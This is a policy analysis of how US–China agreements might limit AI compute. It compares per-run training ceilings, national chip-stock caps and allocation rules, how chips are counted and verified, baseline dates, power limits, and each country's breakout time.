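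Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the argument into an equation:

yearly improvement in efficiency ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of current methods and E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that proportional improvements become harder to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. In this model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

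The equation also gives a rough value for a lead in research compute. If two countries' research compute grows at the same rate, their methods eventually improve at the same rate, but the country with more compute stays ahead by a constant factor:

efficiency lead = (ratio of research compute)^(λ/β)

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of methods and total research effort have each grown about threefold a year, which suggests that λ/β is about 1. A country with ten times the research compute would then have methods ten times as efficient, a lead of 2.1 years at threefold annual progress. If compute made up only half of research effort and the countries had equal numbers of researchers, its methods would be about 3.2 times as efficient, a lead of about one year. Both figures assume that no methods pass between the countries.

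Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute drives progress, but their data do not test whether more experiments lead to better methods. They compared models of different sizes within two families and found that the length of tasks the models could complete rose steadily with training compute, which supports only the link between larger runs and capability.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined the second link more directly by studying how four laboratories changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. In their basic model, researchers and compute replace each other easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Its elasticity is about zero, so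 neither more researchers nor more experiments help without the other. The data do not show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which is hard to reconcile with later evidence that final training runs use less compute than research does.

A ceiling would change the conditions behind the second model. Without one, a full-size experiment takes more compute with each new generation of AI models. Under a fixed ceiling, the compute needed would stay the same, so even the country with 2 million H100e could run more full-size experiments every year as its stock grew. The country with more chips might eventually have more than its researchers could use well, and additional experiments would then add little to its lead.

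Other evidence suggests that many algorithmic discoveries need few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek V3 and adds up the compute used in the original experiments. The researchers who introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A limit of eight H100s per developer would still have allowed about half of the methods. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow Chinese progress in algorithms.

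That conclusion is probably too strong. Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing on large models. The compute used for a new method has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend a typical method in 2028 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP. A country with 2 million H100e could still run around 6,000 experiments of that size in 90 days. China therefore has enough compute to discover methods, but its shortage would matter more when researchers have many ideas to test at full size.

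### How much progress remains when runs stop growing

A lead in research compute helps less if a ceiling leaves fewer improvements to find. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and they estimate that others reduced it by less than another factor of ten.

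Most of the remaining gain came from the transformer and from a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. Both save more compute in larger runs. Together they account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new methods may therefore have come from using a few old ones at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gain would have been much smaller if training runs had not grown. A per-run ceiling would end that source of progress for both countries.

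The experiments used very small models, though, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results over about five orders of magnitude. They did not test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI thinks that better data, including data written by models, may explain much of recent progress. Its senior researcher Anson Ho guesses that, across all stages of training, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with a range of 2 to 50. If better data does explain much of the progress, the country with more chips could still use its surplus to improve its models without larger runs.

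### How quickly methods reach the follower

Methods leak to competitors through papers, new employees and the behaviour of the models themselves. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks this leakage is why the leading companies in both countries have stayed within about a year of each other. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less training compute.

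Even a company that understood a rival's new method at once would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments and other research than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. American laboratories also learn from Chinese papers and open models. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, helps the follower more. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text from Anthropic's Claude, while developers have transferred much of DeepSeek R1's reasoning ability to smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

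MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, a tenfold lead in efficiency would last seven to ten months, rather than the two years it would last if methods never leaked, and a 3.2-fold lead would last three to five months rather than one year. The leader would keep finding new methods, so the follower might remain some months behind indefinitely. Even under a shared ceiling, the American lead in capability could therefore stay at about today's seven months. It could be longer if the United States blocked distillation and kept its methods secret.

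Using AI in research could make the surplus more valuable. A laboratory that can run AI researchers on its chips can use a larger stock to run both more researchers and more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would begin to accelerate on its own if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the current effect at about 9% and rising. But experiments would still take time and chips. In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold. A ceiling on run size does not limit this kind of research, so an agreement meant to stop it would also have to restrict the research directly, as MIRI's draft does, or limit the number of chips.

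## How a cap on national chip stocks works and how the allocation rule decides who gains

A national stock cap restricts the surplus compute that a per-run ceiling leaves free. A country at its cap can divide its chips between training, experiments and serving users as it likes, but it cannot add to the total. To write such a cap, governments first have to agree which chips count and which country each chip belongs to. They then need an allocation rule to turn the count into a limit for each country. Depending on these choices, a stock cap can keep the American lead in chips at its present size, reduce it or end it.

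### Capacity or number of chips

The simplest cap would limit the number of chips, but chips differ too much in speed for this to work well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from April 2026, lists about 4.4 million chips that Chinese companies made or legally imported. Together they equal only 1.37 million H100e, so the average chip is worth less than a third of an H100. About 1.5 million are H20s, a slow model that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules and that is worth about 0.15 H100e per chip.

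A cap on the number of chips would also favour the country that can buy the fastest replacements. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, while Huawei's Ascend 910C is 0.76 times as fast. If each country could hold a million chips, and the United States replaced all of its chips with B200s and China replaced all of its with 910Cs, the United States would have 2.5 million H100 equivalents and China 0.76 million. Under a cap measured in H100 equivalents, an operator would have to retire five H100s for every two B200s it added, so the total would stay the same.

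Measuring chip stocks in H100e also introduces a bias, because the unit ignores memory. The H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving users. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, but if that is right, they can serve users at least as well as the same number of H100s. A cap in H100e would therefore encourage both countries to buy slow chips with fast memory, unless the agreement also limited memory.

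Governments would also have to agree on how many H100e each Chinese chip counts as. ChinaTalk estimates that chips made in China total 904,000 H100e, with a range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from converting Huawei's chips, because it is unclear whether they reach their advertised speed in practice. Under a fixed cap, China would have a reason to argue for a low conversion rate, since it could then hold more of these chips.

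### Location, owner or user

The American company Oracle built a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, for ByteDance. Its chips count as Malaysian if classified by location, American if classified by owner, and Chinese if classified by user.

The ratio between the US and Chinese stocks depends considerably on how China's stock is counted. The table compares several counts of China's stock with the roughly 14.4 million H100e located in the United States, which is 72% of a world total of 20 million.

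| Chips counted as Chinese | China's stock | US stock relative to China's |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own legally | 1.1 million H100e | 13 times |
| The same, with other Chinese chipmakers | 1.4 million | 10.5 times |
| The same, with smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 8 times |
| The same, with chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 5 times |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other rows come from a ChinaTalk article. A second ChinaTalk article reached the same total, about 2.8 million, by working out how much compute China's models need. The two authors worked independently, but they trust the figure only to within an order of magnitude. The first ChinaTalk estimate has a 90% confidence interval of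 1.8 to 4.8 million, which would make the American stock three to eight times the size of China's.

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item, at about 1 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). Chinese companies can probably use them for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The chips in one data centre can train a model together however far away the customer is, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. A count that leaves out rented chips would therefore understate China's capacity for frontier training.

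Smuggled chips raise a different problem, since China would have to declare goods it obtained in violation of American law. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) drew on indictments and press investigations and found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100e, about a quarter of what China acquired by other means. The true figure is probably higher. When ChinaTalk's author learned of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, the estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. An agreement could offer an amnesty for these chips or require China to give them up. If it did neither, China would have good reason to keep them hidden.

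About 18% of the world's AI compute, or 3.6 million H100e, is in neither the United States nor China. That is more than China has at home. If the agreement counted all of it with the American stock, the United States and its partners would have nine times as much as China. The ratio would fall below six if the agreement instead counted the million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's. Leaving third countries out of the cap would be risky for both sides, because companies could build there whatever the cap prevented at home. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a data centre takes 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 months in the United States, so American companies would lose little time by moving.

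### How American export rules assign chips

The United States already faced these problems when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which limited how much chip capacity most countries could import. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) between 2025 and 2027. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equalled about 50,000 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. A country that adopted American export controls could have its limit doubled.

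The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips counted against the host country's allocation unless they went to a company that the American government had vetted. The most trusted companies could import chips without using any of that allocation, and other vetted companies received allocations of their own. A country with a limit of 50,000 H100s could therefore have hosted many more if vetted companies owned them, but the government never enforced the rule.

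Its replacement assigns chips by user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides significant computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or has a parent headquartered there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Operators must add up the capacity of linked data centres, so they cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between sites.

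In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. This was legal at the time. The chips amount to about 37,500 H100e, nearly 50 times the new threshold. They are in Japan and belong to a Japanese company, but under the new rule the supplier needs a licence because Tencent uses them.

The new rule also covers changes of use. A data centre that starts to serve Chinese companies after its chips have arrived needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. A stock cap that assigned chips by user would need a similar provision, because a new rental contract could immediately move thousands of chips from one country's total to another's. Inspectors would therefore have to see the contracts as well as the chips.

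Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt. A stock cap that copied this exemption would lose one of its advantages, because inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing.

Counting chips by location is probably the most practical starting point for a treaty, since inspectors can visit a building more easily than they can trace its customers. Chips rented abroad could go on a separate list, with a limit for each country's companies. China might reasonably object if the chips its companies rent abroad counted fully against its cap, because the host country can cut off their access.

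### Checking the count

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes methods a country can use alone, such as satellites and intelligence, from methods that need the other country's cooperation. A country acting alone can learn the broad scale of a rival's investment in chips and power, but little about individual computations. Harack and colleagues think rules about what data centres compute cannot be verified today, though five years of serious effort could change that. Inspectors checking a stock cap can do without much of the technology needed to verify such rules, because they only have to establish how many chips exist and where they are.

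The count would begin with each government declaring its data centres and the type and number of chips at each. Governments would have to use a common unit, because a compute figure depends on the precision of the operations counted. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

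Inspectors could then compare the declarations with production and sales records. This is easier for chips than for most goods because so few companies can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They propose tracking each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and stopping production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Tracking the chips that Huawei makes in China would require access to Chinese factories, or at least reliable records from them.

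Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100e to specific companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't show which building the chip is in. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the total to specific data centres, although it was looking only for large ones.

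Trade records can expose some of the missing chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with chip smuggling. Inspectors could look for similar gaps in shipping, insurance and electricity records.

Finally, inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the factories' records. They would also need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. Satellite images can help them choose where to look, but mainly when the sites are large. In one test, an image-classification program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and none of the smaller ones.

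The same error in counting chips matters more under a smaller cap. A million hidden H100e would be half of a Chinese cap of 2 million but only 5% of an American cap of 20 million. The United States would therefore need a more accurate count of China's chips than China would need of America's, and Chinese officials might resent the more intrusive inspections. Equal caps would remove this difference.

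### Comparing allocation rules

Suppose inspectors count 20 million H100e in the United States and 2 million in China. These round numbers are illustrative. The table shows what different allocation rules would do, in millions of H100e.

| Allocation rule | US cap | China's cap | Ratio | Chips to retire | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 20 | 2 | 10 to 1 | none | none |
| Halve both | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | US 10, China 1 | none |
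| Add 2 million to each | 22 | 4 | 5.5 to 1 | none | 2 each |
| Parity at 10 million | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | US 10 | China 8 |
| Parity at 2 million | 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 | US 18 | none |

Under a **freeze**, both countries keep their existing chips but forgo growth. If both stocks would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in the next year, the United States forgoes 30 million H100e and China 3 million. American companies would also be left with a great deal of unfinished construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that the largest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. They also calculate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, or about 5% of its lifetime value.

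Equal percentage cuts, such as halving both stocks, also preserve the ratio, but the United States retires ten times as many chips as China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a 100-megawatt data centre at roughly $10 billion over its life. Judging by the chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, a data centre of that size can hold about 125,000 H100e, so 10 million H100e would fill about 80 of them, worth roughly $800 billion. The real loss would be smaller, because operators would retire their oldest chips first and could use the buildings for something else.

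A deep cut can hurt the country with fewer chips more, even when both countries cut by the same percentage. A 90% cut would leave 2 million H100e in the United States and 200,000 in China. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 320,000 H100e for 90 days. The United States could still carry out six such runs at once, while China would need its entire stock for almost five months to complete one.

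**Equal additions.** Adding 2 million H100e to each cap lets both countries keep their existing chips. China could double its stock, while the United States could grow by only 10%. However, at 2.5-fold annual growth, American companies would reach their cap in about five weeks, and China would need about nine months even if it grew at the same rate. The ratio of American to Chinese stocks would stay at 10 to 1 for those five weeks and then fall gradually. It would reach 5.5 to 1 only when China had made or imported another 2 million H100e, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of what all Chinese chipmakers had ever sold.

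If both countries were capped at 10 million H100e, the United States would retire half its chips and give up all growth, while China could quintuple its stock. China would start with only 2 million H100e, so the United States would at first have a 5 to 1 lead. China would reach the cap after 2.3 years if its stock doubled every year, or after four years if it grew by half each year. American export controls could delay this further, so China might insist on ending them as part of the agreement.

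The United States could instead sell China 8 million of the H100e that it had to retire. That would bring parity immediately and recover some of the cost. Harack and colleagues say governments could already verify agreements to transfer AI chips, provided that the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. The American government would probably not accept such a sale, because it has spent four years trying to keep the same chips out of China.

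Under **parity at 2 million**, China keeps all its chips but cannot add any, and the United States gives up nine-tenths of its stock. Compared with parity at 10 million, this rule slows AI far more and puts almost all of the burden on the United States.

A cap on chip stocks preserves the existing ratio between the two countries only if it multiplies both stocks by the same number, as a freeze or an equal percentage cut does. If each country instead retired a million H100e, the United States would have 19 million left and China 1 million, increasing the American advantage from 10:1 to 19:1. Governments can also write negotiated shares into the agreement, as the naval powers did in 1922, when they based the ratio largely on their existing fleets. Plan A, a recent proposal, sets national shares for AI chips.

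The allocation rule also affects whether governments would rather declare chips or hide them. Under a freeze, every declared chip raises the country's cap. China would want to count its smuggled and rented chips, which would raise its baseline from 1.4 million to 2.8 million H100e on ChinaTalk's figures. Both countries would be tempted to declare broken or obsolete chips. Under parity at 2 million, declaring a chip does not raise the cap, and the United States would have to retire most of the chips it declared, so it would have a strong incentive to hide some.

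### The baseline date

A freeze preserves the ratio on the baseline date, so a country whose share is rising loses most from an early freeze. It is unclear which country that is. Epoch AI found that the Chinese-owned share of world compute has fallen over time, and American companies have recently been adding chips faster than anyone else. But in most forecasts for the rest of the decade, China's share rises.

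Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It considers two American policies. A transactional policy would let Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud companies. A strict policy would stop most rentals and smuggling and withdraw export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. The last column shows the Chinese cap that would result from a freeze in 2030 if the American cap were 20 million H100e.

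| American policy | Growth of Chinese chip production | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 | China's cap for every 20 million US H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | weak | 7 times | 5 times | 4.0 million |
| Transactional | strong | 7 times | 3 times | 6.7 million |
| Strict | weak | 12 times | 17 times | 1.2 million |
| Strict | strong | 12 times | 5 times | 4.0 million |

China would get a better ratio from a freeze in 2030 than from one in 2027 in three of these four cases. The exception is strict American policy combined with weak Chinese production, where China would do better to accept an early freeze. Chinese leaders who are confident in their chip industry should therefore want to wait, and American leaders who share that confidence should want to freeze soon. If both sides instead doubted China's chip industry, China would be the side that wanted an early freeze.

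Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, also projects that China's share of world AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, with a little under 70% for the United States. It projects that the world total will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031. China's capacity would then rise from about 3 gigawatts to 56, so the growth China would lose under an early freeze is much larger than its current capacity.

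In the same forecast, world capacity grows 2.2-fold a year today but only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, because the machines that make advanced chips are scarce. Postponing the baseline by a year would therefore more than double the permitted total now but raise it by only a quarter in 2031.

The United States can also influence China's baseline directly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing exports of chips like the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its total because nobody knew whether the government would approve them. The American government could permanently lower China's cap by refusing licences until after the baseline date. China would presumably demand a baseline from before the refusals.

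A future baseline date would give both countries a reason to buy as many chips as possible before it arrived. A past date would avoid this rush but require companies to retire the chips they have bought since. If stocks grow 2.5-fold a year, a baseline one year in the past means retiring 60% of the chips. Setting the baseline on the day the governments announce the agreement would be a compromise, although companies that expected the announcement could still buy early.

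The agreement would also have to define when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI counts most chips when the manufacturer delivers them to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and excludes unsold chips in the manufacturer's warehouse. The delivered chips may not be running in a data centre for weeks or months after that. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a three-month delay means that about a fifth of all chips sold are not yet in use. Counting only chips in use would exclude these from the baseline, and the United States would lose many more than China because its companies buy more.

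### Limits on growth and power

Governments could limit how fast each stock grows instead of fixing its size. If both countries could add 20% a year, the ratio would stay at 10 to 1, but after five years the United States would have 50 million H100e and China 5 million. If each could add a million H100e a year, the United States would have 25 million after five years and China 7 million, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

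It matters whether replacements count as additions. Suppose that operators scrap 15% of their chips each year and may install a million H100e a year, including replacements. The United States would lose 3 million H100e in the first year and could replace only 1 million, while China would lose 300,000 and could still grow. Both stocks would move towards the same level:

long-run stock = yearly installations ÷ share scrapped each year = 1 million ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7 million H100e

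After five years the United States would have 12.6 million and China 4.6 million. An equal limit on new installations would therefore move the two countries slowly towards parity, without either having to shut down a working chip.

Some proposals would limit power instead of chips. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. He argues that the next stage, in which AI systems improve themselves, depends on adding huge amounts of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it considerably. China would gain time to build up demand at home, and the United States would gain time to fix its energy supply. Other countries could build more to serve their own populations. Wenger does not propose a number of gigawatts or say how the two countries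 would divide them.

His plan for checking the limit follows the inspection of nuclear facilities. Governments would declare data centres of a gigawatt or more, which are visible from space. Inspectors would keep accounts of processors and memory chips and could visit sites at short notice. But a gigawatt is too high a threshold. An H100 data centre typically uses about one kilowatt per H100e, so a gigawatt corresponds to about a million H100e. Colossus 2 would be just above the threshold, while Huawei's Horinger site would be far below it, even though Huawei's chips use more power. Companies in either country could also stay under it by building many sites of 900 megawatts.

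A limit in watts would affect the two countries differently because Chinese chips use more energy per operation. Europe 2031 puts China's share of world compute at around 5% in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts, which implies that a unit of compute takes about 2.5 times as much power in China as elsewhere. If the United States uses one kilowatt per H100e and China uses 2.5, the illustrative American stock of 20 million H100e needs 20 gigawatts and the Chinese stock of 2 million needs 5. The United States would then have ten times China's compute but only four times its power use.

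| Rule | Resulting ratio of compute, limit in H100e | Resulting ratio of compute, limit in watts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal totals of 10 million H100e or 10 gigawatts | 1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Equal additions of 2 million H100e or 2 gigawatts | 5.5 to 1 | 7.9 to 1 |
| Freeze | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 at first |

Equal limits in watts would favour the United States, because it can do more computation with each gigawatt. The effect of a freeze in watts is harder to judge, because both countries could switch to more efficient chips and increase their compute without using more power. If China matched today's American efficiency and the United States did not improve, China's 5 gigawatts would support 5 million H100e, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall to 4 to 1. If the United States doubled its efficiency first, the ratio would rise to 20 to 1. China has more room to improve, but it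 needs better chip factories, which American export controls are meant to keep it from building.

Unlike a limit in H100e, a limit in watts would also become looser for both countries as chips improved. Operators could gain further by using less power for cooling and other equipment, which according to Epoch AI takes about half of a data centre's total. If a company reduced that share to a quarter, it could run 50% more chips from the same connection.

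## How quickly each country could train past the limit after leaving

Under either kind of limit, a country could break out, which means leaving the agreement or secretly violating it in order to train past the limit. Breakout time runs from the decision to do this until the country has trained the forbidden model, and it depends largely on the country's chip stock. A shorter breakout time leaves the other country less time to notice and respond.

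### The formula

A country's breakout reserve is the chips it could turn to a forbidden run at once. If N is the national stock in H100e and m is the share that the country can redirect, the reserve is N × m. Each H100e performs s useful FLOP per second. Dividing the size of the forbidden run, C, by the speed of the whole reserve gives the time in seconds:

T = C ÷ (N × m × s)

Suppose C is 10²⁸ FLOP, m is 25% and s is again 4 × 10¹⁴, or 20% utilisation. The United States, with 20 million H100e, has a reserve of 5 million. These chips perform 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and finish the run in 5 million seconds, or 58 days. China, with 2 million H100e, has a reserve of 500,000 and needs 579 days.

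A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP is 20 times the size of Grok 4's and ten times the highest proposed limit. Without an agreement, companies might soon do runs this large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would complete 10²⁸ FLOP in 116 days.

The times are sensitive to s. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation when they estimate the cost of training, and at that rate the United States would need 23 days and China 234. Useful speed may also differ between the two countries. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips where they can get them. If poor software halved China's useful speed, its breakout time would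 double from about 580 days to 1,157.

N should include only chips that are running. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that 80% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 was running if installation takes three months, and 60% if it takes six. If the same shares applied to the illustrative American stock, the United States would need 72 or 96 days instead of 58. Under a freeze, this delay would disappear within months as operators installed the last chips delivered.

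N should probably also exclude chips rented abroad, because the host country could cut off access to them. By ChinaTalk's figures, China would need 413 days with its rented chips and 643 days without them.

### Breakout times under each allocation rule

The table applies the formula to the allocation rules for a stock cap, with C, m and s as before. The head start is the number of days between the American and Chinese finishing dates if both countries start training at the same time.

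| Allocation rule | Stocks, US and China | US breakout time | China's breakout time | US head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 20 and 2 million H100e | 58 days | 579 days | 521 days |
| Halve both | 10 and 1 million | 116 days | 1,157 days | 1,042 days |
| Add 2 million to each | 22 and 4 million | 53 days | 289 days | 237 days |
| Parity at 10 million | 10 and 10 million | 116 days | 116 days | none |
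| Parity at 2 million | 2 and 2 million | 579 days | 579 days | none |

Halving both stocks keeps the ratio at 10 to 1 but doubles the American head start in days. The reason is that breakout time varies with one divided by the stock:

head start = C ÷ (m × s) × (1 ÷ Chinese stock − 1 ÷ American stock)

Halving both countries' chip stocks doubles both fractions and the difference between them. A proportional cut therefore gives the United States a longer lead in any race that follows.

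The cut would also benefit China, because an American breakout would take 116 days instead of 58, giving Chinese intelligence twice as long to detect it. But China would be less able to respond. Completing 10²⁸ FLOP within nine months, the longest practical run, takes just over a million H100e. Under a freeze, that would be 52% of China's stock. After the cut, it would be more than China's whole stock but only a tenth of the American stock.

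Equal additions reduce the head start by more than half, but only once China has obtained the extra 2 million H100e. Parity removes the head start, but the level of parity still matters. With 10 million H100e each, the two countries could break out in under four months, compared with more than a year and a half with 2 million each. Parity at 10 million would cut China's breakout time to a fifth of what it is under a freeze, which American officials would probably see as a serious drawback.

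*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause. In the model, a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the response window, the time a country has to detect and answer a breakout, falls below 6.9 months. These numbers come from a scenario rather than measurements, but they suggest that parity at a high level of compute could make an agreement less stable, even if both countries had equal rights under it.

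A per-run ceiling alone does not set N. Each country's breakout reserve is a share of the chips it has built, and both countries may keep building. With current stocks, the times would be roughly those in the first row of the table. The chips would also be in working order, because companies would already be using them.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares chips of this kind to fuel piled up around a fire. The essay criticises Plan A, in which the United States and China restrict software progress while building more chips, but a per-run ceiling has the same weakness. Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop building chips and let software improve slowly, partly because adding chips later would be easy but destroying them would be very hard.

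### Gathering chips, data and staff

The formula covers only the time after the chips begin training. Before that, the country has to take the chips off other work, connect them, prepare the data and assemble a team. If this takes P days, the whole breakout takes P + T days.

P depends mostly on whether the data centres already exist. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months. A country whose chips are already running could skip most of that construction time. But the American reserve of 5 million H100e is more than four times as large as Colossus 2, so even the United States would have to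 link several sites, and it might need new cables between them.

If preparation takes both countries four months, the United States finishes after 178 days and China after 699. The head start is still 521 days, but China now takes about four times as long as the United States instead of ten times. Doubling the reserve of chips would save the United States 29 days and China 289.

A country could do much of the preparation before it left the agreement. Collecting text, writing training code and generating data with permitted models all look like ordinary work, unless the agreement also restricts research. Moving staff is harder to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if many of the best changed jobs at once.

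Getting rid of the chips would lengthen preparation far more than any of this. If governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement, which lets countries keep their chips, may leave too little time to stop a breakout. They accept the shorter time so that people can keep using current AI, and rely on inspection and enforcement instead.

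A notice period before leaving gives the other country time to prepare. Finke recommends four months, based on the fastest data centre construction time, while Scher and colleagues require 12 months. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required more than four months.

Suppose that the departing country gives notice rather than breaking out in secret, and waits until the notice expires before starting its run. Suppose also that the other country may start on the day it receives notice, and that neither needs time to prepare. If the United States left a freeze with four months' notice, it would finish 178 days after giving notice, more than a year before China. With 12 months' notice it would finish after 423 days, still five months ahead. For both to finish on the same day, the notice would have to be as long as the US head start, which is 521 days under a freeze and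 1,042 after stocks have been halved. If China gave notice instead, the United States would need only 58 days and could finish before even a four-month notice expired.

### Central direction of private chips

A 25% share already requires a good deal of coordination in the United States, because it comes to 5 million H100e, more than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI would have needed 166 days for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP on all of its 1.74 million H100e, or 332 days on the half that it used for research and development.

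The next table varies m, with stocks of 20 and 2 million H100e.

| Share redirected | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 days | 1,447 days |
| 25% | 58 days | 579 days |
| 50% | 29 days | 289 days |
| 67% | 22 days | 217 days |
| 100% | 14 days | 145 days |

If one government directs its country's chips and the other doesn't, the difference in m can offset much of the difference in stocks. In an older forecast by the AI Futures Project, China holds 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it into a single national project. American chips remain divided among companies, the largest of which has 15–20% of the world total, or a little under a quarter of the American stock. In the table, China would then need 217 days and the American company about 60, so China would take less than four times as long.

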